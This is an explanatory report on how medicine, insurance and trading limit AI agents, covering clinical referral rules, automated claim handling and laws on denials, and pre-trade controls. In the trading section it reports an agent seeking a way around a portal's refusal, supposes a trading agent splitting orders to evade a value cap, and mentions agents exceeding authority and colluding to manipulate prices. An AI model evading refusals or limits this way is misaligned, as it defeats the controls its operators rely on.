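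Expert raters found AMIE's hidden plans about as safe and appropriate as the doctors' plans, but less practical and less cost-effective. Google still describes AMIE as a research system. Google is now working with the healthcare provider Included Health on a nationwide randomized study, which it announced in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*.

Some companies already divide consultations in a similar way. Vedadi and colleagues describe K Health, a virtual clinic whose chatbot interviews patients and suggests diagnoses and treatments. Licensed clinicians review the transcript and deal with the patient, and a physician must review any prescription before the clinic issues it. The telehealth platform Alan lets patients chat with an agent called Mo, but a general practitioner must rate each reply within 15 minutes and can take over the conversation.

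Very few agents order treatment on their own. The main exception is in Utah, where pilot programs let AI systems handle some prescriptions.

### When an agent should pass on a case

A clinic can keep some dangerous cases away from an agent, as the Boston study did, but only if the clinic knows why the patient is coming. Two of the Boston patients turned out during the conversation to have concerns about pregnancy or mental health that their charts didn't mention.

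Once a conversation has begun, the simplest rule is for the agent to pass anything clinical to a person. The colonoscopy agent in Arkansas works this way, so it has to recognize a clinical question but not judge how serious a symptom is. "Can I take my usual tablets that morning?" sounds logistical, but the answer matters a great deal to someone who takes insulin or a blood thinner.

Other systems look for particular warning signs. Polaris, made by Hippocratic AI, has a separate safety agent that monitors the dialogue while the main agent talks. A third approach is to refer questions the agent can't answer to people. In India, a chatbot for community health workers sends such questions to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. Referral may fail when the model is wrong but confident.

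An agent can miss a dangerous symptom by misunderstanding an answer or by never asking the question, in which case the doctor may never hear about it. Each g-AMIE scenario had a list of ten "red flags", symptoms that might point to something serious. g-AMIE covered 64% of them on average, compared with 40% and 52% for the two human groups. A good clinician wouldn't ask about all ten, so 64% isn't a poor score.

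The opposite failure is to refer too many harmless cases to nurses. Suppose an agent calls 1,000 discharged patients, 20 of whom have a dangerous symptom. If it catches 95% of the dangerous cases and wrongly flags 10% of the other patients, nurses will receive 19 dangerous cases and 98 false alarms, and the agent will miss one dangerous case. The hospital could make the agent less sensitive, which might cut the false-alarm rate to 2%, or about 20 patients. But if the agent then caught only 80% of the dangerous cases, it would miss four instead of one.

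Judging an agent requires knowing both how often it misses serious cases and how often it raises false alarms. Hippocratic AI advertises that its discharge agent passes red flags to a live nurse 99.75% of the time, but an agent that flagged everybody would score 100%. Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* tests for both failures, using summaries of 900 invented patients, 640 with serious conditions and 260 without. Serious cases make up 71% of that test, far more than in most clinics, so a false-alarm rate that looks tolerable there could overwhelm a nurse in practice.

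### How much harm bad advice could do

The most detailed evidence comes from *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), which describes NOHARM, a test based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. The test has 100 cases in ten specialties, plus ten variations of each case with irrelevant details changed. For every case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions by how much harm taking or omitting each one would cause. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed.

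In results from mid-2026, following the AI's advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Tools that search medical literature or guidelines before answering did best. All the models did worse when irrelevant details changed.

In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had reacted badly to an immunotherapy drug, with unstable blood pressure and bluish skin. She wanted to continue, and her next dose was due in two weeks. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave one of the weaker answers, which was to go ahead with the dose but add extra medication and slow the infusion. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose, consulting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist.

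That was a harmful recommendation, but more than 80% of severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out a test the patient needed. Omissions are especially hard for a human reviewer to catch, because the doctor has to think of the missing test rather than question a dangerous drug listed on the page. A doctor who has come to trust the system may not look for what is missing.

*IatroBench* (2026), a separate test of omissions, scores the harm from missing advice on a scale from 0 to 4. GPT-5.2 scored no higher than 2 on ten urgent scenarios, but it scored 4 on a scenario about harm reduction, which usually means making a risky behavior less dangerous. A hospital that tested the model only on emergencies could have missed this weakness.

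The NOHARM percentages aren't rates of injury to real patients. The automated grader was strict and often counted advice as missing if an answer only implied it. Many omissions involved counseling or follow-up, which a doctor might have handled anyway. The cases were puzzling enough to need a specialist, so error rates may be lower in routine care. Models released since mid-2026 may also do better.

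Wu and colleagues also gave six cases each to 101 physicians. The doctors wrote better plans with AI help, but they still scored below many AI systems working alone. On average, they exchanged fewer than two messages per case with the assistant, and they often left out its good advice. If they had adopted all of its suggestions, their plans would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the assistant's own. Leaving the decision to a doctor prevents some errors, but it also means some good advice goes unused.

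### Should AI only assist?

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organization of US doctors, adopted a policy in 2026 that AI should be an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. The AMA wants physician oversight whenever AI is used in patient care, and standards that let doctors see the evidence behind a recommendation (*AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*). Its chief executive, John Whyte, argues that patients deserve decisions guided by a physician who understands their individual needs.

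The American Medical Association (AMA) framework *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (August 2026) states that "the objective is not to preserve every task physicians perform today". It allows some tasks to move to other staff, patients or technology, but calls for physicians to help decide which ones. Physicians' income and status depend on that decision and the AMA represents them, so its arguments need careful examination, though they aren't wrong for that reason.

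The counterargument is that withholding care also does harm. Patients in American cities wait an average of 23.5 days for a routine physical with a family doctor, according to a 2025 survey that Kayser cites. Wu and colleagues compared AI advice with taking no action. In the NOHARM cases, taking no action could have caused severe harm 37% of the time, which is worse than following any of the models they tested.

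Comparing AI with no care is fair for someone who has no other way to get advice, but it is too generous to AI for most patients, whose realistic alternative is seeing a doctor later. The harm from waiting varies. Three weeks probably makes no difference to a healthy person's annual checkup, but it could be disastrous for someone with an undiagnosed cancer or a failing kidney.

A shortage of doctors also justifies giving agents some tasks more than others. Will Kimbrough, an Amazon health executive, told the conference Kayser covered that primary care doctors lose a lot of time to extra work of doubtful value. If so, agents could shorten the wait by taking over paperwork, without making any medical decisions. Where the doctor's own time is the bottleneck, the g-AMIE arrangement could help while leaving the decision to a doctor. An agent supervised as closely as the one in Boston could not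 help, because a physician watched every conversation and a second clinician still had to see the patient.

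## Insurance claims: small payments automated, denials left to people

A hospital agent usually prepares work for a clinician, whatever the clinician decides. Insurers are more likely to treat approvals and denials differently. They typically limit their software to certain types of claims below a set amount, and let it approve claims but leave every denial to a person.

The cap limits what a single mistake can cost. If software handles 10,000 claims of up to $500 each and wrongly pays 1% of them, the insurer loses at most $50,000. But the cap doesn't limit the number of mistakes. If the software accepts forged receipts, it will keep accepting them until somebody notices, and a fraudster who knows the limit can claim $490. So the type of claim matters as much as the amount. Software can check a claim for spoiled food against the weather record, but the only evidence for a $400 necklace lost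 on holiday may be the customer's word.

Letting software pay small claims but not deny them makes sense because the two kinds of mistake harm different parties. An insurer that pays a claim it didn't owe loses money and can find the loss in its accounts. If it wrongly denies a claim, the customer loses and the insurer saves money, so the insurer has less reason to look for the error and may not learn of it unless the customer complains. The restriction must also cover reductions, since software that cuts a $250 claim to $50 has denied most of it.

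### Allianz's spoiled-food claims

Allianz's Project Nemo handles claims of up to 500 Australian dollars but has no authority to approve them. Maria Janssen, an Allianz executive, says that "payout decisions are never automated".

Each of Nemo's seven agents has one job, so the claims professional who makes the decision can see which check caused a problem. If the weather agent found no storm near the customer's home, the professional could ask whether the power had failed for some other reason, without rechecking the policy. The separate agents should also be easier to adapt to other kinds of insurance.

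Spoiled-food claims arrive in large numbers after a storm, when staff are busy with more complicated claims, so a simple one could take four days or more. Allianz reports that Nemo cut processing and settlement time by 80%, which would reduce a four-day claim to about 19 hours. The agents' work takes less than five minutes of that. Removing the human decision could save at most the remaining time, which seems a small gain for a customer who has probably already bought new food.

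These figures come from Allianz and measure only speed. They don't show how often the professionals reject the agents' recommendations, which would be far more useful for deciding whether a person should still make the decision.

Allianz built Nemo in under 100 days and deliberately kept it narrow. It has said it is exploring the same approach for travel delays, simple car claims and property damage assessments. A travel delay resembles spoiled food, because an airline's records can confirm it. Property damage is harder, since the agent would have to judge from photographs what broke, when, and what the repair should cost. Allianz Australia won an industry award for Nemo in 2026. Its announcement and Insurance News' *Canstar salutes Allianz's 'smart tech' for food spoilage claims* both still describe Nemo as a tool for spoiled food.

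### Lemonade's automatic payments

The American insurer Lemonade lets software pay some claims. In an early post about its claims bot, AI Jim, Lemonade explains that its algorithms decide only whether to handle a claim automatically. The bot then either pays at once or passes the claim to an employee. Lemonade later said it never uses AI to decline claims automatically. Its facial recognition software flags claims that one person seems to have filed under several identities, and human investigators review them.

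London Business School's *How Lemonade tore up the insurance rulebook* reports that Lemonade's bot takes the customer's first report of a loss 96% of the time. This figure includes claims that the bot records and then hands to a person, so it is not the share of claims the bot settles.

A straightforward $250 claim would wait for a professional at Allianz, while Lemonade's bot could pay it within seconds. Both companies would send a suspicious claim to a person. But Allianz's professionals see all claims, and Lemonade's employees see mainly the ones the software didn't pay. This difference matters when the software's selection of claims affects who is denied.

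Other insurers use AI widely, though not necessarily to pay claims. The Florida House of Representatives' *Bill Analysis* (2026) cites surveys by the national association of state insurance regulators in which 88% of 193 car insurers and 70% of 194 home insurers used or planned to use AI or machine learning. In claims work, they mentioned analyzing accident photographs, estimating settlements and detecting fraud.

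### When a denial can stop treatment

Wrongly denying a food claim leaves a customer $250 poorer, but a patient whose insurer refuses to cover a treatment may go without it. Winning an appeal months later won't make up for rehabilitation the patient missed.

Most patients don't appeal denials. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, gives figures for Medicare Advantage, the private version of America's public insurance program for older people. In 2023, these plans decided nearly 50 million requests for prior authorization and denied 3.2 million. More than 80% of appeals succeeded, but people appealed only about 12% of the denials, leaving roughly 2.8 million unchallenged.

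California (*SB-1120 Health care coverage*, 2024) and Arizona (*House Bill 2175*, 2025) have passed laws that leave such denials to people, and Florida came close with *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026). The three bills set quite different requirements for the person who decides.

| | California | Arizona | Florida (failed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insurance covered | Health | Health | Most kinds, including health and workers' compensation |
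| Who must make the denial | A licensed physician or other licensed professional competent in the clinical issue | The insurer's medical director, after reviewing it individually | Anyone with legal authority to adjust or deny the claim |
| What the reviewer must do | Consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances | Use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation | Analyze the facts and the policy independently of the AI, then check the AI's output |
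| Names AI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Status | Enacted September 2024 | In effect after June 30, 2026 | Died in the Senate, March 2026 |

California's law forbids software to "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Without the last two verbs, an insurer could let its software leave a request unanswered or approve only half of a treatment. Software also can't base its conclusion only on data about groups of patients. Insurers must decide ordinary requests within five business days and urgent ones within 72 hours, and must give the doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for a denial.

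The law is less clear about automatic approvals. It reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for a licensed professional (see also the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *California implements new AI and software regulations for insurers*, 2024). A strict reading could include approvals. But another part of the law requires a licensed professional only for denials and modifications, so insurers can reasonably argue that their software may still approve requests.

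An earlier version of Arizona's bill would have banned AI from denying claims. The final law doesn't mention AI, so the medical director has the same duty whether a recommendation comes from a program, a nurse or an outside contractor, and the law will stay relevant as the technology changes. Its weak point is that it bars the director from relying "solely" on a recommendation, and a director who reads the software's recommendation and then glances at the patient's record has used two sources. The law also sets no minimum review time and requires no record of how the director reached the decision.

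Florida's bill was much stricter about evidence. Insurers would have had to record who made each denial, the date and time, and the basis for it, including anything the AI had provided. An inspector could have used these records to spot an employee who denied hundreds of claims in an hour. A lawsuit accuses Cigna's doctors of denying claims in batches at about one a second. Denial letters would have had to state that AI wasn't the sole basis for the decision. The bill still allowed software to recommend denials, and committee staff explained that only denials and reductions needed a human reviewer.

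The drawback of Florida's HB 527 was that someone would have had to repeat the analysis for every claim the insurer refused. AIF's *Daily Legislative Brief from March 5, 2026* (2026) records that the Florida business group opposed the bill. According to the Florida Senate's *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026), the bill's official history, the House passed it 108 to 0 on March 5, but it died in the Senate Rules Committee eight days later.

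### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays for care directly rather than through a private plan, has rarely required doctors to get prior authorization, as Cottrill, Biniek and colleagues explain in *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026). In January 2026, CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, began testing wider use of prior authorization in New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington. The pilot, called WISeR, will run until the end of 2031.

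According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, technology companies review requests for a short list of treatments, such as skin substitutes, electrical nerve stimulation and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis. CMS excluded emergencies, inpatient-only services, and anything where a delay would put patients at substantial risk. Like Allianz, CMS set a limit by type, but it based that limit on the harm of waiting as well as the risk of waste.

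CMS wants automatic approvals "wherever possible", but a clinician with relevant expertise must review a request before a company can refuse it. CMS calls the refusal a "non-affirmation", because the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times, discuss it with a reviewer, or treat the patient anyway and bill Medicare. However, DLA Piper (2026) notes that a formal appeal is possible only after the doctor has provided the treatment and submitted a claim, so somebody has to risk paying for the treatment first.

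The companies receive a percentage of the savings from their reviews, which gives them a reason to refuse. CMS tries to counter this by auditing their decisions, reducing payments for inaccurate ones and removing companies that make too many errors. A company must also process resubmissions at its own expense, and it earns nothing from a refusal if the claim later succeeds on appeal. But that last penalty applies only if the doctor goes ahead with the treatment. If the patient gives up after the refusal, there is no appeal, and an audit is the main remaining way to find any mistake.

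### The nH Predict lawsuit

UnitedHealth, which owns the largest American health insurer, faces a lawsuit over whether physicians or software denied its patients' care. The software, nH Predict, compares a patient with about six million others in a database to estimate how long the patient will need care after leaving the hospital. It is a prediction model, not an agent, but the dispute would be much the same if an agent had produced the estimate.

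The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare stopped covering his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) summarizes the main allegation, that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used nH Predict to deny coverage. The company had promised in its insurance documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make those decisions.

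The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials, and that they won about 90% of those appeals. The 90% covers only appealed denials, so it doesn't support the "90% error rate" that news reports and social media posts have claimed. At these rates, patients would have appealed 20 out of 10,000 denials and won 18. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the other 9,980 denials might include thousands of mistakes or very few.

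It is also unclear how much the software contributed. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that federal investigators found about 95% of appealed denials for skilled nursing care ended in approval, compared with 97% for requests that naviHealth had processed. Because the two figures are so close, the high success rate on appeal is weak evidence about nH Predict in particular. A Senate investigation provides stronger evidence of a change, finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures, so the increase isn't enough to establish which of them was responsible.

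In *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group replies that its care coordinators, about 2,000 nurses, physical therapists and other staff, may approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator can't tell whether care is medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, physicians who review any case that might end in a denial. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) reports the company's statement that nH Predict only helps staff and families plan a patient's care.

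Even if this is accurate, the software could influence which cases reach a physician. HEALTH CARE un-covered describes internal documents in which naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the projected length, and reports that employees who missed it risked discipline. A coordinator with that target could approve a longer stay but would have a good reason not to.

No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law blocked most of the claims, but let the patients pursue the ones based on the company's own insurance documents. In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, whether the company designed it to replace physicians' decisions, and how the company's internal AI Review Board oversaw it. The order also covers the coordinators' performance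 evaluations and pay, but not the software's source code or data.

In May, Magistrate Judge Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the patients until December 31, 2026 to seek permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected. The case should be ready for trial around December 2027. UnitedHealth has since tried to add another defense. The patients opposed this in the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), arguing that the request came more than a year late.

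### Choosing who faces scrutiny

Software that approves some claims immediately also selects the ones that people will examine, so it can affect who is denied without issuing any denials itself. The law firm Bricker Graydon's *When life hands you lemons, a computer judges you* argues that if Lemonade's bot refers people with darker skin or non-native English speakers to human reviewers more often, they will wait longer for their money, and the referral itself may make the reviewer suspicious. The article doesn't show that this has happened.

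Suppose, for example, that two groups of customers each file 1,000 valid claims. The software immediately pays 95% of the claims from the first group but only 80% from the second, and sends the rest to human reviewers. The reviewers wrongly deny 10% of the valid claims they see, whichever group they come from, so they deny five claims from the first group and 20 from the second. Customers in the second group are four times as likely to have a valid claim denied, even though a person makes every denial and the reviewers are not biased.

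The insurers answer that a person still decides each of these cases on its merits. UnitedHealth says its medical directors review each patient's clinical information individually, and Lemonade says its investigators examine the claims its software flags. They could add that having people review every claim might be worse. In the example, if people reviewed all 2,000 claims and made mistakes at the same rate, they would wrongly deny 100 from each group. Both groups are therefore better off with the software, even though it treats them unequally.

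I find no flaw in the arithmetic, but it assumes that reviewers judge a flagged claim just as they would judge any other.

A reviewer who sees only suspicious claims may start to expect fraud. The second group would be worse off than under full human review only if the reviewers' error rate rose from 10% to above 50%, which seems unlikely. But any increase would hurt the honest customers whose claims the software flagged.

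The answer also works only if the insurer uses the software to speed up approvals. If it uses the software to find payments to cut, people may examine cases that nobody would have questioned before. The rise in UnitedHealth's denial rate would fit that pattern but doesn't prove it.

The legal rules deal with this problem unevenly. Florida's requirement of an independent analysis would have made reviewers less dependent on the software's recommendation, but it wouldn't have changed which claims they saw. Arizona's law has the same limitation. California bars software from discriminating, even indirectly, and lets regulators inspect it, so they could compare how often it refers different groups of patients for review. The state's ban on delay might also apply if the software sends some patients' requests to a much slower queue.

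In WISeR, CMS plans to exempt doctors from most reviews for a period if their requests nearly always meet Medicare's criteria, an arrangement known as "gold carding". Doctors can know the threshold and try to meet it, but a patient whose request meets the criteria may still face a review because of the doctor's earlier requests.

Insurers could measure directly how the software's flags affect reviewers. They could remove the flags from some suspicious claims, mix those claims with ones the software would have paid, and give them all to reviewers who don't know which are which. If those reviewers denied far fewer of the suspicious claims than colleagues who could see the flags, the flags would be causing denials.

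## Trading: order limits, supervision and stop switches

Stock trading firms have relied on software for decades, and a trading algorithm may send thousands of orders a day without anyone approving them. Yet many of these firms won't let an agent built on a language model send any orders.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports a survey the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms. Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed agents. But no more than 9% expected to use them to execute trades within the next year, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide on trades by itself, according to a Financial Times report summarized in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

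### How an agent differs from a trading algorithm

Suppose a fund wants to buy 1,000 shares of a company at about $80 each. A simple trading algorithm might buy 100 shares every five minutes and pause whenever the price goes above $80.50. Engineers can replay last year's prices through it, and the same prices will always produce the same orders. If it trades badly one day, they can find the faulty line of code, fix it and replay that day.

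An agent with the same instruction might buy everything at once, spread the purchase over the afternoon, or wait after reading a news story. It might also act differently in two tests with identical data, because language models usually generate text partly at random, and a small difference in an early step can change all the later ones. Engineers can estimate the error rate by running each test many times and counting the bad results, but they can't fix a single line of code and know that the error is gone. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November 2026 that developers struggle to make their models "explainable, and replicable" (CNA, *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*).

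Ruppert adds that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees. Someone who has worked at a small fund for a month would probably question an $80 million order, because the fund has never bought anything that large. An agent may not know what is normal there unless someone tells it.

Some older algorithms also use machine learning, and even a simple one can surprise its owners when other firms' programs react to its orders. But a firm decides when to change its own algorithm, whereas a supplier may update the model behind an agent. In the British survey, only 24% of firms said they understood their suppliers' AI systems in depth. For the most important of these systems, 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

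### The checks before an order reaches the market

Separate software checks each order before it reaches the market, whether a person, an algorithm or an agent wrote it. Suppose the fund's agent misreads 1,000 shares as 1,000,000, turning an $80,000 order into an $80 million one. The limits below are invented, but the types of check are standard. The last column shows a smaller mistake, an order for 10,000 shares.

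| Check | Example limit | 1,000,000 shares ($80 million) | 10,000 shares ($800,000) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price band | $76 to $84 a share | Passes | Passes |
| Maximum order value | $5 million | Blocked | Passes |
| Position limit | 100,000 shares of one company | Blocked | Passes |
| Message rate | 20 orders a second | Passes | Passes |
| Credit limit | $20 million in total | Blocked | Passes |

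The price band compares the order's price with the recent market price. It would catch a misplaced decimal point, such as $800 for $80, but this agent got the price right. The cap on order value stops the order because it is 16 times too large.

The agent might then try again. When Australia's Medicare portal refused to give an OpenAI agent information, the agent looked for a way around the refusal. A trading agent could similarly get around the cap by splitting its order into 16 orders of 62,500 shares, worth exactly $5 million each. The first would pass, but the second would take the fund to 125,000 shares, so the position limit would block it. The fund would still own 61,500 shares more than it wanted. The position limit also has to count orders that the exchange hasn't filled yet, or the agent could send all 16 before the first was filled.

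A limit on the message rate catches an agent or algorithm that is stuck in a loop, for example one that keeps sending new orders because it never receives confirmation of the first. The credit limit covers everything the fund has bought or ordered through its broker. If the fund had already used $16 million of its $20 million limit, the broker's software would refuse a $5 million order.

The order for 10,000 shares passes every check although it is ten times too large. An order for 1,000 shares of the wrong company would pass too. These checks limit how much a mistake can cost, but they don't test whether a trade makes sense. A fund that normally places orders of $80,000 could block both mistakes in the table by capping its agent's orders at $200,000. But this tighter limit would also block the occasional large order that the fund wants, and staff who keep asking for exceptions may eventually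 get the cap raised permanently.

If a bad order gets through, a stop switch can cancel whatever the exchange hasn't filled yet. But stopping everything at once can do damage. A firm that buys one stock and sells a similar one to reduce its risk could end up with only half the trade.

### What the rules require

In the United States, the main rule on these checks is Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. It applies to brokers with direct access to the market, including those that send customers' orders there. It requires controls that reject orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital threshold, and orders whose price or size suggests a mistake (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011).

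According to the SEC's explanation of the rule, published on govinfo, the controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive" control. A customer's agent can't raise its own credit limit, because the limit is in the broker's software. The broker must also restrict its trading systems to authorized people and immediately report completed trades to its surveillance staff. According to a summary on Mondaq, the broker must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

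The SEC lets brokers choose the size of their limits, and some choose badly. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* describes firms that exempted certain order types from their price checks or set unreasonable capital thresholds for their trading desks.

The European Union's equivalent is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6, which the UK kept in its own law after leaving the EU. It applies at an earlier stage than the American rule, requiring firms that trade by algorithm to test a new algorithm before using it. According to a summary by the FIX Trading Community, which maintains a common technical language for orders, later checks must include price collars that automatically block or cancel orders outside set price limits, both order by order and over a period. Maximum order values must also keep unusually large orders out of the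 market.

RTS 6 also requires the system to disable an algorithm once it has applied its strategy a set number of times, and to keep it off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. That seems a particularly good rule for agents, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem.

Firms must also be able to cancel any or all of their unfilled orders immediately. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, says that a single decision should be enough to do this, and that firms should have gradual procedures to avoid disrupting the market. Under the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, trading venues must limit how many orders each member sends per second, manage volatility and run their own pre-trade controls.

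These rules apply whether or not a language model wrote the order. The pre-trade checks therefore work just as well for agents, but the testing requirement fits them less well, because an agent that passed a test might later act differently in the same situation.

### Knight Capital: $460 million in 45 minutes

The best-known failure of these controls involved an ordinary rule-based program at Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, on August 1, 2012. According to the SEC's 2013 order against Knight, the firm had prepared new software for sending orders to exchanges, but a technician copied it to only seven of its eight servers. The eighth still contained a function that Knight no longer used, and the new orders switched it on. The function was supposed to send small orders until it had filled a customer's larger one. But an earlier change to the code had cut it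 off from the count of shares already traded, so it kept sending orders after the customer's order was filled.

While handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, involving over 397 million shares. Knight lost more than $460 million.

Each order was small, so a cap on order value would have done little, but a limit on the total would have stopped the trading early. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but hadn't connected it to anything that could block orders. Its computers had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

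Knight's staff then made things worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old function on those as well. Knight later paid $12 million to settle SEC charges that it had violated the Market Access Rule, according to Mondaq.

Firms can let algorithms trade without checking each order partly because the code is predictable and partly because automatic limits act faster than people. Knight's limits were missing or disconnected. An AI agent needs the same limits, and its less predictable behavior is a reason to set them tighter.

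### Citigroup: 711 warnings

In Citigroup's case, a person made the mistake and then overrode the warnings. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, found in 2024 that a trader in London had meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million on May 2, 2022. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field and created a basket worth $444 billion.

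Citigroup's systems blocked $255 billion of the order. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm that sold in smaller pieces, and $1.4 billion of shares had been sold across Europe before the trader cancelled the order.

A pop-up had listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible, and the trader could dismiss them all without scrolling down. The FCA criticized Citigroup for having no hard block to reject the whole basket and found that its real-time monitoring escalated the alerts too slowly. The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million, and the bank lost $48 million on the trades.

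The hard blocks stopped more than half of the basket without needing anyone's attention, while the warnings stopped none of it. An agent that prepares orders shouldn't be able to dismiss warnings on its own, and having a trader dismiss hundreds at once is not much safer.

### What regulators say about agents

FINRA published its 2026 oversight report on December 9, 2025 (Greenberg Traurig, *Providing Useful Tools*, 2025). The section on agents, in FINRA's *GenAI*, was new. It describes agents as acting "without predefined rules or logic programming", which makes them harder to test than older algorithms. The risks it lists include agents that exceed their authority, multi-step reasoning that is hard to trace, and badly designed rewards that lead agents to make decisions that harm investors.

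FINRA suggests that firms consider how to monitor what an agent can access, where to put a human check, and how to record and restrict the agent's actions. These suggestions add nothing to the existing rules. Steve Randich, FINRA's chief information officer, has also said that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI" (IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*).

In *Our approach to Agentic AI* (November 2026), Britain's FCA similarly expects firms to show that they understand how autonomous their systems are and can control them "in real time and in stress situations", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*. The firm and its senior managers remain responsible, even if a supplier built the agent.

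The FCA wants firms to report significant near-misses as well as failures, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). This could be very useful in trading. If an agent misreads an instruction and a cap blocks the resulting $80 million order, the firm loses no money, so it would never learn of the mistake if it recorded only losses.

Some risks are invisible to any single firm. If 50 firms use similar agents and each agent sells $4 million of the same stock after the same news, every order is under a $5 million cap, but the market has to absorb $200 million of sales. The British survey gives some reason to worry about this, because the three largest suppliers of AI models through programming interfaces accounted for 54% of the relationships firms reported, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).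 Agents built on the same model may make similar mistakes, though they won't necessarily make the same trades, since their instructions and data differ.

The Bank of England told Parliament in April that it was testing for this kind of herding (Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026)). By July it was exploring stop switches for AI trading (Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026)). Such a switch would be harder to use well than a firm's own. If many agents are selling, stopping them could calm the market, but stopping the agents that are buying would leave fewer buyers for those sales.

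Agents might also learn to cooperate against other investors. 凤凰网 describes a Wharton study in which simulated trading programs ended up manipulating prices by responding to each other's actions, without communicating. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, raised collusion as a risk in November. Legal 500 notes that he didn't call for new regulations. Hall sees agents as a new case of the old problem that someone acting for you may not share your aims.

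### What firms let their agents do

In the British survey, 80% of the firms that answered in full used agents to support decisions that people make, and 46% said they had agents that could carry out actions within predefined rules. Those actions needn't involve money and could include sorting documents or updating a record. Some 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The categories overlap because one firm can have several agents.

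The survey relies on firms' descriptions of their own systems. It groups banks, insurers and investment firms together, so it can't show what share of trading firms use agents to execute orders. Coding and office productivity were clearly the most common uses across the firms surveyed.

Individual companies follow the same pattern. CNBC reported in July 2025 that Goldman Sachs was testing Devin, an agent that writes software, under the supervision of its engineers. Bloomberg reported the same month that the hedge fund company Man Group was using a system called AlphaGPT to come up with trading signals, write the code for them and test them on past data. People review the signals before the company trades on them. This avoids much of the testing problem, because the agent produces a fixed set of rules that researchers can test as often as they like.

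CNBC reported in February 2026 that Goldman has also worked with Anthropic on agents for trade accounting and for checking new clients. Trade accounting includes reconciliation, or comparing the bank's record of a trade with the other party's. An agent that finds a difference of 1,000 shares can send it to an employee before anyone changes the books. In the client checks, which are compliance work, an agent can collect documents and point out what is missing. Ruppert describes other compliance agents that monitor trading for signs of manipulation or insider dealing. A missed case can be serious, but a false alarm usually just takes up an investigator's time.

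Execution is the exception in these examples. A large firm also has less to gain from using a language model for execution, because its existing algorithms split and time orders faster and more cheaply.

### Agents that trade for customers

Several brokers give their customers' agents more freedom than the big banks give their own. In May 2026, the American broker Robinhood began letting customers connect agents such as Claude to a separate investment account. The agent can buy and sell shares without asking first, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. Robinhood notifies customers of every trade and lets them disconnect the agent at any time, but customers bear the losses.

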